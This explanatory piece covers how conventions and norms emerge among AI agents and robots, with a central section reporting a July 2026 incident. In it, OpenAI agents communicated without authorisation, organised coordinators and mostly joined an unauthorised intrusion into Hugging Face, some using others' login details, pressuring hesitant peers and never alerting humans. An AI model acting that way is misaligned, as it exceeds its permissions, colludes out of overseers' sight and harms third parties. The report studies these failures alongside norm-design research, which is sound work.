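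These benefits disappear if silly rules reduce punishers' payoffs too much. In the model, punishers lose a small amount in every interaction to show that they are punishers. If they lose 0.02 each time and there are 19 silly interactions for every important one, a punisher loses 0.4 per important interaction, twice what the average victim gains. Under these conditions, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. Even when punishers lost less, silly rules did not benefit a stable group whose members already knew how many punishers there were.

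At the charging station, a silly rule might require robots to flash a light before unplugging. A newcomer could see within an hour whether the others punish robots that don't, whereas it might wait days to see a robot overstay. But this would show only whether the robots enforce rules, not whether the rules are good. The model contains no harmful rules, and a ban on linen robots using the fast socket would be just as informative if the others enforced it as often. Robots could get the same information from a public record of punishments, without a pointless rule.

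The argument is more persuasive where robots share a space with people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, without answering, whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would make it harder for human drivers to tell whether others still enforce the important ones. They also argue that when a machine can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. But it can't identify those from sanctions alone if the penalties are the same, as they were for Köster's agents, which lost 35 points for eating either the harmless berry or the poisonous one.

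## Software agents that organised themselves in July 2026

The agents that learned to punish played games that researchers had set up. In July 2026, about 1,200 software agents at the AI company OpenAI developed conventions even though nobody had meant them to interact. Each was a language model that could run commands on a computer. OpenAI had given each a cybersecurity test to work on alone, but they communicated without permission on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into another company, Hugging Face.

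METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of how the agents organised themselves. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied over 70,000 messages and files, most of them posted between 8 and 13 July, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential details from the published report.

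### Finding and answering messages

Agents began their messages with "zz" because their tool for reading the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages near the top. About 1.2 million of the board's roughly 20 million entries began this way, most of them fragments of files. To METR, the rest did not look like deliberate messages, so nearly every agent that wrote on the board seems to have used the prefix. The agent that started the board may have got the idea from an item it happened to see called "zzhacked".

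The prefix was partly arbitrary, since "zy" would also have worked if every agent had used it. But once most messages began with "zz", an agent had a good reason to use it too, so that others would read its messages.

Agents also chose names, many of which included a task number. Agents 23619B and 23619E, for example, were probably working on the same problem. A typical question began with its type, such as ASK, followed by the names of the recipient and sender and apparently the time. It ended with the label under which the recipient should post its answer. In one exchange, the answer began with exactly the label given in the question.

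With this format, the agents had less to agree on beforehand, because each question included instructions for answering it. The format would help robots from different makers only if they could read such instructions, as language models can.

### Mailboxes, invented twice and then copied

On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, because the main list had become too long. It announced the mailbox, but nobody used it.

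About five hours later, agent 23619E had the same idea for the same reason, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Within minutes it tried to leave a message in 23619B's mailbox, found that 23619B didn't have one, and sent an ordinary message instead. 23619B wrote to 23619E's mailbox five hours later. About three hours after that, an agent looked at a third agent's new mailbox and made one like it, which is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. The copy eventually received 124 entries.

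A mailbox is useful only if others write to it, so this was a coordination game. But an agent that tried the new convention too early lost little, because it could still send an ordinary message.

The agents never agreed on a name for the new folders. Some used "INBOX" and others "MAILBOX", but this caused few problems because a message could include the full address for replies.

The agents were nearly identical, which makes it less surprising that they separately invented the same practices. About 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had also learned from text in which people use inboxes and put work on hold, so they were probably adapting familiar practices.

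The agents may have looked for one another because of their training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to agents generalising from training in which they were supposed to work together. Later experiments are consistent with this. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of parts of the incident, agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports that agents began coordinating after the researchers added one line to the agents' configuration that listed a shared board.

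An earlier incident suggests that shared instructions can create a focal point. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) analysed thousands of edits that OpenAI agents made to a public German wiki for programmers between May and July. Four naming schemes that agents proposed failed within hours. The format that caught on combined four items that every agent had in its prompt and could expect the others to have. Lütje cautions that the data can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as a tendency for copies of one model to act alike. Robots from rival companies would share neither a model nor a prompt.

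### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The agents shared files and computers, and developed markers to avoid disrupting one another's work. METR doesn't define these markers, but their use is fairly clear from the messages. Agents wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for now, VETO to object to a proposal, and STOP, presumably, to tell others to end something they had already begun. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a resource or a piece of work.

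In one case, agent B owned a file that only B was supposed to write to. The file disappeared and B didn't respond, a situation the agents' rule didn't cover. Agent D had a copy, but in its reasoning it weighed whether breaking the single-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It found a precedent in which agent C had waited for a time and then acted, so it announced a countdown. Nobody vetoed the plan, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and promised not to write to the file.

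The same procedure could also be an empty formality, as when another agent announced a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. An agent that checks the board once every ten minutes would have a 1 in 15 chance of seeing such a proposal in time. If ten such agents would object, there is still about a 50% chance that none of them would see it in time.

Compliance with HOLD varied too. OpenAI describes agents that waited after one asked the "swarm" to hold, but also an agent that complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking a shared queue. In a case METR found, an agent issued a HOLD and then discovered that somebody had changed its files anyway. These accounts mention complaints and countermeasures, but no regular sanctions like those the agents in the berry worlds learned to use.

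Agents also needed to know who had posted the markers, but anyone could write under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, each publishing a key that others could use to check whether later messages came from the same sender. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR mentions a later group of agents that found the board and adopted signing from the first group. The practice therefore outlasted some of its original users, unlike a drop-in robot footballer's estimate of its teammates.

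| Convention | Messages using it, up to 13 July |
|---|---|
| Addressed to or from a named agent | 24,778 |
| Mailboxes | 19,504 |
| Coordination markers, including plans and claims to tasks | 3,810 |
| Signatures | 429, from 19 agents |

These figures from METR overlap, and the first is probably too low. The third includes only messages that begin with a marker, so it leaves out a HOLD in the middle of a sentence.

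None of the figures measures how often agents complied, which would require counting how many agents saw each HOLD and how many of them went ahead anyway. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which compares the agents with people improvising communication in disasters, notes that researchers still need to examine compliance systematically. Many agents clearly understood HOLD as a convention, but it's uncertain whether they followed it reliably enough for it to be a norm.

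### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. METR calls the newcomer PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the founder was running out of computing budget and the newcomer had more. The newcomer noted that too many agents were duplicating one another's work and began to hand out tasks.

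This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took over. Agents that accepted its tasks often passed parts of them on. METR randomly sampled 30 runs and found that in 9 of them the agent had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share of runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

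The group had in effect produced a manager, which Axios calls the "new boss" in a "sprawling hierarchy". Simon also describes an emergent hierarchy, but notes that there is no evidence of a stable rank, enforceable commands or control over resources.

Simon's description fits the numbers better. Even when the coordinator was active, other agents sent about nine tenths of the assignments. METR also used an automated classifier to look for the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the intrusion during its busiest hour, and only 25 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The coordinator could only suggest what an agent should do next, whereas a traffic light linked to a robot's brakes could force the robot to stop.

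Coordination didn't depend on one agent. Other agents directed the intrusion and sorted participants into "lanes". The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as most important had all stopped by early 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at once, but a different agent became an important coordinator the next day.

Robots that start without a manager might therefore acquire one that no designer chose. In a hospital, the manager could be whichever robot has the longest battery life and the best notes on blocked corridors. Such a manager might be useful, but designers would need to decide in advance which instructions the other robots may accept from it.

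### Coordination, beliefs and purpose

Simon separates three questions that are easy to run together: whether the agents coordinated well, whether their shared beliefs were true, and whether they stayed within their authorised purpose. (By a belief, he means a statement that agents made and acted on.)

METR judges that the agents as a group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve the agents' scores. Lütje likewise found no robust link between coordination and progress in 510 groups of runs from the wiki incident, although the traces of progress were incomplete.

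METR warns that its analysis may also exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, did most of the analysis. METR says it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

The agents wrongly expected a grader to check whether they had solved their tasks by the intended method, and they organised much of their work around this belief. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Simon argues that agreement among the agents added no evidence, because they were repeating a claim from the same document. Signatures couldn't help either, because they show who sent a claim, not whether it is true.

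The agents did better with claims they could test. When their computers kept restarting, an early theory was that they lacked memory. The theory lost support after agents reported restarts on computers that had been using little memory. Other agents quickly rejected a forecast of the next restarts after it failed. This is consistent with Simon's suggestion that a group's ability to correct itself depends partly on whether its members can check claims. Delivery robots could check whether a corridor is blocked by driving there, but they might spend months repeating a false claim about what the hospital wants.

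The answer to the third question is no. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the intrusion soon joined in, although many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Agents sometimes followed the group's conventions in place of their original limits. For example, one agent that had obtained somebody else's login details treated the absence of a HOLD as permission to use them. A HOLD could prevent two agents from interfering with each other's part of the intrusion, but it did not make the intrusion any more acceptable.

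Some agents objected. One refused because the intrusion was "clearly unethical", according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), and OpenAI reports that others "walked away". Another asked the group whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as manipulative. Yet the agent that vetoed the email appears to have been a leading participant in the intrusion. METR found that ethical concerns very rarely limited what agents did. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

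An agent that refused stayed out of the intrusion, but the others could continue without it. Agents that hesitated also faced pressure from their peers. OpenAI describes one that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its instructions. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

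## Simulated societies whose norms are scored against designers' values

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised themselves to do something OpenAI had never authorised. Agents that punish rule-breakers can also uphold a bad rule as firmly as a good one. Designers therefore need ways to keep robots' norms consistent with the designers' values. They can select the rules before the robots run, give the robots motives that affect which rules they follow, or review the rules during operation. Researchers have tested all three approaches in simulated traffic, though some of the most ambitious ideas for review are still proposals.

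### Selecting rules that no agent gains by dropping

*Norm synthesis* means automatically generating and testing candidate rules for a population of agents. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues built a program that does this for cars at a simulated junction.

The program starts with no rules and no list of dangerous situations. It watches for collisions. When two cars collide, it goes back one time step and records what each car could see in the four cells around its front. It treats this situation as a game in which one car has the role "left", the other has the role "right", and each can go or stop. It then writes four candidate rules:

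- Never give way, which forbids nothing.
- Give way to the right, which forbids the left car to go.
- Give way to the left, which forbids the right car to go.
- Always give way, which forbids both to go.

A quarter of the cars receive each rule. Whenever the same situation comes up again, the program records how the cars did. A car gets 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for going safely. A rule's *fitness* is the average reward it brings, with recent meetings counting for more. The program then changes the share of cars that use each rule:

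new share = old share + old share × (rule's fitness − average fitness)

Suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. A car that never gives way avoids a collision only when it is on the right and meets a car of the other kind. This happens in a quarter of its meetings, so the rule's fitness is 0.25. A car that gives way to the right gets 0.7 whenever it is on the left and 1 in half of its meetings on the right, for an average of 0.6. The average fitness of all cars is 0.425, so the share that never give way falls from 50% to about 41%. This change in shares models cars copying others that do better.

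A rule is *evolutionarily stable* if no car gains by abandoning it once nearly all the others follow it. "Give way to the right" is stable in this sense. When every car follows it, each averages 0.85. A single car that always gave way would average 0.7, one that never gave way would average 0.5, and one that gave way to the left would average 0.35.

Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, which took an average of 54 rounds of 200 time steps to settle. The program found 64 different situations of four kinds:

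| Situation | Number found | Rules the cars adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cars should stop | 12 | Give way to the right (49%) or to the left (51%) |
| Both cars should stop, for example because of a wreck | 7 | Always give way (100%) |
| A car follows another that might stop | 40 | Stop to keep a gap (90%) or go (10%) |
| A car reaches the back of a queue | 5 | Stop (100%) |

(One table in the paper has the 90% and 10% the other way round, but the text and a later experiment support the figures given here.)

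The even split between right and left is to be expected, since the choice is arbitrary. The 10% of cases in which cars learned to keep going are more worrying. With these rewards, going is better than stopping whenever the risk of a collision is below 30%, so a rule that causes a crash one time in four can be stable.

The researchers also varied the reward for stopping. When it was 0, the cars never gave way and avoided no collisions. At 0.7 or 0.8, they avoided up to 93% of them. When stopping was worth as much as going, the cars avoided every collision by standing still indefinitely.

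The method therefore finds rules that suit the cars, whether or not the designer approves of them. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that it can't produce a norm for a goal the agents don't share, and they planned to add sanctions to make this possible. At the charging station, "unplug at 80%" would die out because a robot always gains by staying plugged in.

To test stability, they started 100 simulations with every car following a selected set of rules and added cars with random alternatives in every round. After 400 rounds, the cars had returned to the original rules in every simulation. But the test may have been too easy, because the published fitness formula multiplies a rule's payoffs by the share of cars already using it, which puts any new rule at a disadvantage. If 99% of cars never gave way, a car that gave way to the right would average a payoff of about 0.36, and the others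 0.005. Yet the formula would score the new rule at 0.007 and the common one at 0.010. If the program follows the formula exactly, it could reject better rules just because they are rare.

### Scoring a rule against stated values

Fitness indicates whether agents will keep a rule, but designers also want to know whether the rule is any good. The computer scientists Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra measure the *value alignment* of a norm, the degree to which the outcomes of following it agree with values that the designers have stated. For each value *v*, the designer writes a function *f*ᵥ that scores any state of the society from −1, where the value is badly violated, to 1, where it is fully respected. The designer then simulates the society many times under a set of norms *N* and averages the scores of the final states:

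alignment of *N* with *v* = [*f*ᵥ(*s*₁) + *f*ᵥ(*s*₂) + … + *f*ᵥ(*s*ₖ)] / *k*

Here *k* is the number of runs and *s*₁ is the state at the end of run 1. A program can then search for the norms with the highest alignment.

For example, suppose 90 cars an hour reach a junction from a main road and 10 from a side road. One rule always gives the main road priority, while the other gives cars from the side road a turn once they have waited a while.

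| | Average wait, main road | Average wait, side road | Average wait, all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main road always first** | 0 seconds | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
| **Side road gets turns** | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 6 seconds |

Let the efficiency score be 1 minus a twentieth of the average wait for all cars, and the fairness score be 1 minus a twentieth of the average wait on whichever road waits longer. If every run gives these same averages, the alignment scores are:

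| | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Main road always first** | 0.8 | −1 |
| **Side road gets turns** | 0.7 | 0.25 |

"Main road always first" scores higher on efficiency, and giving the side road turns scores higher on fairness. The formula doesn't set how much each value counts, so somebody has to decide. If the designer takes a weighted average of the two scores, the main-road rule wins only if efficiency gets more than about 93% of the weight.

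Even that figure depends on the fairness scale. Suppose the designer decides that fairness reaches −1 only when a road waits 400 seconds instead of 40. The fairness scores become 0.8 and 0.925, and "main road always first" now wins if efficiency gets more than 56% of the weight, although the traffic is the same. Choosing the scale is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights, and is easier to overlook.

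The fairness score also depends on whether the designer averages the waits before scoring them. Suppose two roads are equally busy, and cars settle by chance on a convention that gives one road permanent priority. One road waits 40 seconds in half the runs, and the other road waits 40 seconds in the rest. If the designer averages the waits over all runs first, each road seems to wait 20 seconds and the fairness score is 0. Montes and Sierra's formula scores each run separately and gives −1, which correctly reflects that one road does all the waiting in every run.

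### Giving agents a motive to be fair

Instead of choosing the rule, designers can let agents form one and give them a motive to soften its effects. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, tried this with a framework called Cha, whose agents have a form of guilt. (The researchers call guilt a convenient metaphor. In the program it is a number.)

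Cars arrive at a simulated junction from four directions, cross it and leave for good. When two cars are about to enter the same cell, each goes or stops and learns from the result. Both get −6 if they collide, and a car that goes while the other stops gets 5. A car that stops loses more the longer it has waited, up to 6. No central program recommends a rule. Each car passes on what it has learned to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so a norm can persist after the cars that formed it have left.

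With equal traffic on both roads, the north–south cars got priority in 508 of 1,000 runs and the east–west cars in the other 492. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, the east–west cars learned to stop, which kept the average delay low. Learning this took about 25,000 time steps. After the researchers reversed the traffic, the cars replaced the norm with its opposite in about 6,000 steps.

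The norm that formed is much like "main road always first", and can leave cars on the quieter road waiting. Guilt is meant to correct this. It builds on *inequity aversion*, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory that even self-interested people care about how others fare relative to them. When car *i* has priority over car *j*, it subtracts a penalty from the value it assigns to going:

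guilt = −β × max(cost of *j* − cost of *i* − *c*, 0)

A car's cost grows with the time it has waited. The difference in cost that a car tolerates is *c*, which was 4 in the experiment. The weight of guilt, β, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (the most), and Mashayekhi and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Suppose a car that hasn't waited meets one that has waited four steps. The waiting car's cost is 4.6, so the penalty is 0.3. If it has waited six steps, its cost has reached the maximum of 6 and the penalty is 1. The penalties add up with each meeting. If a car's value for going is 5 and its value for stopping is −0.5, six meetings with cars that have waited six steps lower the value of going to −1, and the car starts to give way. From then on, it gives way whenever the difference in cost is above 4. In effect, the norm now has an exception: cars on the quieter road stop unless they have already waited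 about four steps.

Mashayekhi and colleagues switched on guilt only after the cars had settled on a norm, because otherwise the cars might never have settled on one, especially with a high β. The experiment therefore shows that guilt can soften an existing norm, but not that it can lead agents to form a fairer one.

With guilt, 425 cars had to wait six steps, 35% fewer than the 650 without it. The researchers connect this result to the philosopher John Rawls' principle of improving the position of whoever is worst off. On a strict reading, that position did not improve, because the longest wait was six steps in both cases.

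They also conclude that guilt reduced the average delay, but their calculation covers only cars that waited at least four steps. Cars that yielded out of guilt had usually waited less than that, so the calculation probably leaves out much of the delay they took on.

The researchers then compared Cha with two other systems, again with 30% more traffic on the north–south road. An unobstructed car takes 19 steps.

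| | Average travel time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Cha** | 19.98 steps | 0.98 steps |
| **Silk, in which a central program recommends norms** | 22.65 steps | 3.65 steps |
| **Traffic lights that respond to arriving cars** | 24.53 steps | 5.53 steps |

These gains may have little to do with guilt, because the comparison doesn't include a version of Cha without it. The traffic lights were also a fairly weak baseline. A light could stay green for as long as cars kept arriving, so a steady stream on one road could hold up the other indefinitely.

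Another difficulty is that each car needs to know how long the others have waited. Mashayekhi and colleagues assume that cars can tell and share their experience truthfully, and they give every car the same β. A company that set β to 0 in its own fleet, or exaggerated how long its cars had waited, would benefit from the other cars' guilt without giving anything up.

### Reviewing norms while the robots run

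Designers who can't foresee every effect of a norm can revise it once they see how it works. Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz have automated part of this. Their program records how often agents obey each norm and whether the whole system meets its objectives. It learns how the two are related and changes the sanctions accordingly.

At the charging station, a new cabinet might block the robots' view, so that they miss more violations and the old sanction no longer deters overstaying. If overstays and queues both increased, a revision program could raise the sanction. If only overstays increased, it could treat the norm as no longer useful. Mashayekhi and colleagues object that this kind of revision is centralised, so a single failure can disable it.

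In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (multi-agent systems), Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) propose letting the agents themselves help revise norms. An agent that sees a need for change sends a request to a *synthesizer*, a special agent that knows the system's goals and can observe everything its assigned group of agents does. The request describes the situation, gives the reason for the change and may suggest a norm. The synthesizers draft a norm, discuss it and vote. If they agree, a final authority called the "Oracle" must approve it. The other agents then decide whether to adopt the norm, and it counts as having emerged once a set share of them do.

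An agent might make a request because obeying the current norms led to a conflict, because breaking a norm repeatedly turns out to be rational, because a norm forbids something useful, or because it has found a better way. Morris-Martin and colleagues argue that agents will often notice such problems long before an outside observer does. They also appeal to the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for governing shared resources, under which the people a rule affects should help to change it and rules should fit local conditions.

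In the hospital, the linen robot could report that beds block the same corridor every Monday and ask for a norm about swapping loads there. Once approved, the norm would be available to every robot in the building, whereas the simulated agents that propose plans to each other in a park can immediately settle only their own meeting. But the framework comes from a position paper, which has no experiment showing that synthesizers would draft good norms. It also takes requests only from agents, so a patient whose lunch is always cold can't send one unless somebody adds a way to do so.

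*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general proposal. Its authors include Dell'Anna and several researchers behind Cha and the synthesizer framework. The paper considers systems in which each software agent or robot acts for a person or organisation, its principal. Such a system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms agree with its members' values. This differs from an equilibrium in a game, because a norm that nobody gains by breaking can still conflict with what everyone values.

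Two processes can bring values and norms closer together. In *norm revision*, the organisation changes the norms. In *value reflection*, a member reconsiders which values matter most to it, or discovers a preference it was unaware of. A robot would consult its principal about this when necessary.

Ajmeri and colleagues want systems to measure misalignment continuously, both for single members and for groups. Members may comply because they share the value behind a norm or only because they fear a sanction, so counting violations isn't enough. At the charging station, robots of both kinds unplug at 80% while others are watching, but only those whose designers built in concern for the queue do so unobserved at night. Members could also give the organisation feedback by deliberately breaking a norm in a low-risk way and explaining why. A robot might stay on the charger past 80% for an urgent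 delivery of blood and record the reason.

Norms need to change quickly enough to fit the circumstances but slowly enough that members can still coordinate. Ajmeri and colleagues suspect that there are tipping points at which a shift in values forces a change of norms, or a successful norm changes what people value. Nobody yet knows where these points are or how to detect them. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

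Equilibrium is also a doubtful goal by itself, because a system can reach it by lowering expectations. If robots always bring the linen late and the ward staff eventually stop minding, values and norms match again, but the patients are no better off. Ajmeri and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, in which an organisation keeps changing its norms to satisfy passing demands. They accept that getting near equilibrium may be good enough, and that some disobedience can be healthy.

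### When a reviewer becomes a manager

Someone who revises norms while the robots are operating could be acting as a designer or a manager, depending on what they decide. A designer can set a general rule, such as "Meals go first between noon and one", which the robots still have to apply each time they meet. An order such as "Meal robot 3, go now" settles a single encounter, which is a manager's job.

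Frequent revision can turn rule-setting into deciding individual cases. If two robots meet every ten minutes and the reviewer updates their priority every five, each rule covers at most one meeting, so the reviewer is deciding each meeting separately, even if every instruction is written as a rule.

It also matters whether the robots have to wait for an answer. Some of Waymo's cars stood still in the San Francisco blackout because they were waiting for one. If an Oracle approved new norms once a week, the robots could act in the meantime. If they had to stand in a blocked corridor until it replied, the hospital could end up with the same kind of backlog. A simple test is to disconnect the Oracle for an hour and see whether the robots carry on under the latest rules.

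Designers can run the program that Morales and colleagues built in a simulation before any cars drive. The program could also run on a real road, where it would give cars rules as they drive and learn from real collisions.

Designers may still want a manager in reserve. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a governance board for every robot swarm, with members from the affected community, the operating team and outside experts. The board could order changes to how the swarm operates. It would watch closely during a probationary period and less closely once unexpected behaviour had become rare. Human operators would also monitor the swarm and could withdraw all the robots after a serious accident. A board that revised the rules every few months would be doing a designer's work, and the operators would be acting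 as managers whenever they intervened.

### Cases and values that designers leave out

Morales and colleagues' program discovers situations that nobody listed, but only if they lead to something the designers have defined as a conflict, such as a collision. Two cars that wait for each other forever don't collide, and both get 0.7, the normal reward for stopping, so the program would not detect a standoff like the ones in Austin. Designers could define long waits as conflicts too. But the candidate rules only forbid actions the cars can already take, so none of them would get a car to back into a driveway unless reversing was already one of its possible actions.

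Guilt can apply in more situations because it depends on how long each agent has waited, not on the layout of the road. It might help at a lobby or doorway that no rule mentions. However, two robots in a standoff have usually waited equally long, so neither registers guilt and both stay where they are. Review can deal with any situation that somebody notices, but usually only after it has gone wrong at least once.

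When values conflict, Cha gives every step of waiting the same weight, whether a car is carrying a parcel or a sick passenger. Mashayekhi and colleagues leave to future work the question of when a car with a sick passenger may break the norm that tells it to stop. Montes and Sierra's measure could include a separate score for urgent journeys, but somebody would have to think of it and choose its weight. Review has the advantage that the people affected can argue about the weights after seeing the results.

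When values change, the stability of a norm becomes an obstacle. Suppose every car gives way to the right and the city wants them to give way to the left. With the rewards that Morales and colleagues used, a car gains by switching only once more than half of the others have switched. The designers would have to update most of the cars at the same time or start with a very large group committed to the new rule. Cha's cars replaced their norm by themselves, but in response to different traffic. If people came to care more about fairness, a designer would still have to change β or *c*.

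Measures can also mislead because of what they leave out. The cars that stood still forever had a perfect record on collisions. Mashayekhi and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, even if everyone is badly off. Without guilt, the 0.1% of cars that waited longest all waited six steps. With guilt, some of them waited only five, which raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.11 even though those cars were better off.

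Neither traffic experiment included pedestrians, so a rule could keep cars moving steadily but leave no gap for anyone to cross without affecting its scores. Reviewers can catch such an omission only if they use information other than the score that selected the rule. If a hospital chooses a norm because it minimises the robots' delay and then reviews it by checking that same delay, the norm will pass every time. Complaints from patients and staff would be more useful for the review.

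### Tying a rule to what robots can sense

A simulated car always receives correct information about whether another car is on its right. Physical robots have to work this out, so designers must connect each term in a norm to something the robots can measure or do. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti developed a formal way to do this, which they call *grounding*.

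The method starts with an abstract norm such as "a goalkeeper must defend its goal". Grounding assigns a particular robot to the role of goalkeeper, a behaviour such as blocking to the action of defending, and a physical object to the goal. A program then checks that every robot in a role has at least one behaviour for each of its obligations, and that the role has neither too many nor too few robots. The norm "the robot on the left must reverse" would fail the first check if one of the robots couldn't drive backwards.

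The norm also needs a precise meaning, which Tomic and colleagues define as the set of all sequences of events that comply with it. They describe these events using variables such as a robot's position or which behaviour is active. In one of their examples, a robot buys a battery by handing cash to a woman called Sally, who takes it and hands over the battery. If she hands back the cash instead, both have made the same giving and taking movements, but the program detects that no sale took place.

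They tried the method on a children's game in which a catcher chases a runner, who has to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word that begins with each one. The robot catcher couldn't drive to a chosen place. It could only follow signals from radio tags in the floor towards a tag reader that the runner carried, so this became its version of "catch". When a child wearing the reader in a special shoe replaced the robot runner, the researchers changed only the role assignment and kept the same rules.

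This could be useful to robots from different makers, since each maker could connect the same public norm to its own hardware. But the demonstration doesn't show robots coordinating by themselves, because a central program called the Institution Manager did the grounding and planning.

The check also covers only what each robot can do, not whether two robots measure the same thing. In the corridor, each robot could connect "right" to its own position, pass the check, and still collide with the other. Designers would need to test the groundings against each other. They could run both robots' programs on the same recorded meetings and count how often exactly one program outputs that its robot should go. They would need to take the same care with guilt, because if one maker's robots count waiting time from when they slow down and another's from when they stop, the robots will disagree about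 who has waited longer.

### Testing the whole group

Winfield and colleagues point out that robot swarms are designed to produce emergent behaviour, which most engineering treats as a fault to fix. They adopt ten safety questions from earlier work by Hunt and Hauert, three about individual robots and seven about the swarm. For example, one question is whether a single robot can hurt somebody, and another is whether the swarm's emergent behaviour can.

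Robots that are safer individually can still cause problems as a group. Winfield and colleagues imagine small robots that deliver parcels and pastries around a neighbourhood. They recommend that each robot stop when it is about to hit something, which makes that robot safer. But they warn that the robots could gather in one place and block a road or a hospital entrance, so the designers must also prevent crowding.

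Before deployment, the framework would require simulations of the swarm, trials with real robots and the operators' controls, and formal checks of the individual robots and the whole swarm. People from the affected community would help assess the risks before and after the design work. During operation, the swarm would record what every robot senses and does, so that investigators could learn from near misses. The framework is untested, because the authors knew of no commercial robot swarm when they wrote the paper and their four case studies are fictional.

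In Shoham and Tennenholtz's example, four robots deadlock because each gives way to the robot on its right. Two or three robots with the same rule always get through, so group tests are needed because testing every possible pair would not reveal the problem.

A hospital would have to test the robots together, in the numbers and mixture it expects in its corridors. Winfield and colleagues assign this task to the team that designs the swarm, but robots from rival companies have no common design team. Unless the hospital or a regulator does the testing, the whole group will be tried out for the first time during normal hospital work.
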